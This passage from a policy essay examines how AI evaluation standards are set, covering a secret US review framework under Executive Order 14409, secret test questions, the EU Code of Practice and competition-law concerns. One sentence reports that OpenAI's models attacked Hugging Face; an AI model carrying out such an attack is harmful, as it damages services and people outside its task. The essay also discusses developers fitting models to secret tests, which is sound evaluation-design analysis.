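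The US government planned something comparable for software flaws in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that join voluntarily. The clearinghouse finds and confirms flaws and coordinates the distribution of patches, which people can install without knowing how an AI model found the flaws.

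A minimum testing time is harder to accept on trust than a patch, which users can try out. Only someone who has read the same records can check whether 15 days is right. The body could publish its method of analysis before it sees any data, so that it can't choose one to suit the result. A second team could then repeat the analysis, and the body could report any disagreements to the committee.

The order provides no outside check of this kind for its own tests of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority both to set the threshold for the most capable models and to decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, including one run by MITRE. These centres already have secure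 buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money.

But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. They would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. A university or a research centre with a different sponsor could do the repeat analysis.

Competition law allows a neutral body to collect sensitive information more easily than rivals can exchange it, but the body must not pass one developer's plans to another. Its analysts should therefore stay separate from the committee and give its members only conclusions that have been checked for clues about individual companies.

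### Public requirements with secret questions

A standards body can publish what a model must achieve and keep the test questions secret. NIST, for example, has tested companies' facial recognition systems since 2002. Companies submit their software without revealing the source code, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies don't have. It then publishes each company's results.

In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms, many of which wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The public learned about this industry-wide problem without seeing the code or the photographs.

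A developer can learn about secret test questions from its scores. If it submits many slightly different versions of a model, it can see which changes raise the score and gradually fit the model to the test. To limit this, the examiner can cap the number of attempts and replace the questions. An enclave like the one in the Gemini trial could also stop the developer from reading the questions as its model answers them.

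A developer that fails the test may suspect that a question was wrong or ambiguous, but it can't check because the questions are secret. The examiner could publish a random half of the questions after the test. Outsiders could then use the published half to judge the quality of the secret half, and the examiner would need fewer new questions for the next test than if it had published them all. An independent panel could hear appeals about the secret questions.

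Rivals exchange nothing under this arrangement, so it raises the fewest concerns about collusion, but they could still use a test to exclude a competitor. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a standards organisation and vote to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled that the steel company in the case was not immune from competition law. Unlike the maker of plastic conduit, which knew how it had lost, a company that failed a test because of a biased secret question might never find out why.

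A standard can also state how well a test has to work without prescribing the test. The developer with the easily copied safety test could show that its test catches 95% of models deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability. Other developers could reach the same figure with their own tests.

Someone still has to decide whether 95% is enough. NTIA observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may describe how to measure a risk without saying how much of it is acceptable. Legislators or regulators can decide this in public, because the answer depends more on how much risk people will tolerate than on any company's secrets.

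### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409 also gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a way to review advanced models before release. They had to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

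The order protects developers well by making access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and limits on use. The public has much less information. The order classifies the benchmarks, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, even though the order does not classify it.

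OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes smaller and open-source developers as largely excluded. Both accounts could be right if officials invited a few small companies and left out most of the others.

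Leaks have revealed some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks and excludes open models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mix of administration officials will review them. The final version has no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), even though officials completed it shortly after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

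#### The government's reasons

The administration has explained very little. One White House official said that leaving things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House didn't respond when asked for the reasons.

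There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A test of hacking ability may contain unfixed software flaws, and a precise threshold could show a developer how to stay just below it. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Any developer can compare its model with that number, though the amount of training computation is a crude measure of danger.

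These arguments don't justify hiding the procedure. Attackers gain little from knowing which officials review a model, how long they take or whether a company can appeal.

#### The coalition letter

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI] et al., 2026). They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. The government could publish most of this while keeping its test questions secret.

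Publication would also let outsiders look for mistakes. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it hasn't seen. Independent experts could discuss the kinds of ability the tests cover even if they never saw the questions.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain the framework, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records but redacted almost everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unreleased on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted to know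 how much the industry had influenced it.

#### Whether large developers gain

ARI and its allies warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, where an industry controls its own regulator. A developer that has read the framework can plan its tests and release date around the review. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies that haven't been briefed may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining.

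The advantage is probably small so far. The framework is voluntary and covers only the most capable closed models, so most small companies have nothing to submit. Open-weight developers don't have to delay a release for it, and Fortune notes that excluding them could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could become something companies are expected to follow. If federal buyers or insurers began to ask whether a model had been through the review, a new competitor would have to meet criteria that its established rivals had known, and perhaps influenced, from the beginning. Publishing the framework now would remove much of the rivals' advantage and do little harm to security.

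### Europe's code and the accord's internal standards

The EU wrote its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice much more openly. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version that July, so anyone could see how a requirement changed. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

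Readers of the drafts could comment on the code's figure of 20 working days for most outside tests, but the drafts didn't include developers' confidential records of what shorter tests had missed. A neutral body could have reviewed those records and shared its conclusion while keeping the consultation open to the public.

The White House accord takes a third approach and leaves each of its six signatories to set its own minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitments, as Stan reports them, don't require the companies to use the same text, consult anyone or publish the result.

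| | American review framework | EU Code of Practice | Accord's internal standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Federal agencies | Independent experts | Each company |
| Who can see drafts | Selected companies | Anyone | Whomever the company chooses |
| Whether the public can read the final text | No, as of 6 October 2026 | Yes | Only if the company publishes it |

Six documents could set six very different minimums. If the companies privately agreed on one, they might choose a level that all of them already met, and they could face questions under competition law. They would do better to give the documents to NIST or another neutral body, which could publish the requirements the documents share and the points on which they differ. A standards committee could start from that summary, and no company would have to reveal the details of its controls.

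### Who is missing from the room

Small companies can often join a standards committee in principle, but three years of meetings take a lot of staff time. Reading the published standards also costs money. NTIA calculated that buying the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in responses to its consultation would cost more than $1,700.

Written consultations are cheaper to join. NIST has experimented with "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to comment before passing them to a standards body. *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (rafalfryc, 2025) argues that smaller developers have more to lose if auditors see a model's architecture, because rivals need less computing power to copy a small model. It recommends giving auditors the training data and ordinary access to the finished model, but not the architecture or training procedure. xAI, which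 guards its data sources closely, would probably want almost the reverse. A committee that heard only from large developers might therefore fail to protect the secrets that matter most to smaller ones.

A standard written by closed developers might require open-weight developers to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model, which they can't do once people have downloaded the weights. The American framework avoids such conflicts by leaving open models out, but this means its drafters learn less from the developers of those models. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a process that depends on American security clearances can't include their developers. China's national standards body takes part in the ISO/IEC committee, however, so an international standard has a better chance of reaching those developers.

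Civil society groups and academics rarely have a product to protect, so a developer has less reason to fear showing them its records. The EU funds organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests to take part in European standards work. These organisations can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote on the final text.

Vetting could give some of them access to the evidence as well. The conditions would have to be public, because people can't apply without knowing how to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the executive order for not explaining how to become a "trusted partner" and wants NIST to publish the selection criteria. Academics would also need permission to publish their conclusions, or many would have little reason to spend months on the work.

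Vetting helps small companies less, because their engineers work for rivals of the developers whose records they would read. These companies could instead nominate an expert who works for neither side, and civil society groups could do the same. Public money or a levy on large developers could pay these experts to read the confidential evidence behind a proposed requirement. Before the committee votes, each expert should be free to publish an opinion, including a dissent, on whether the evidence supports the requirement, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets.
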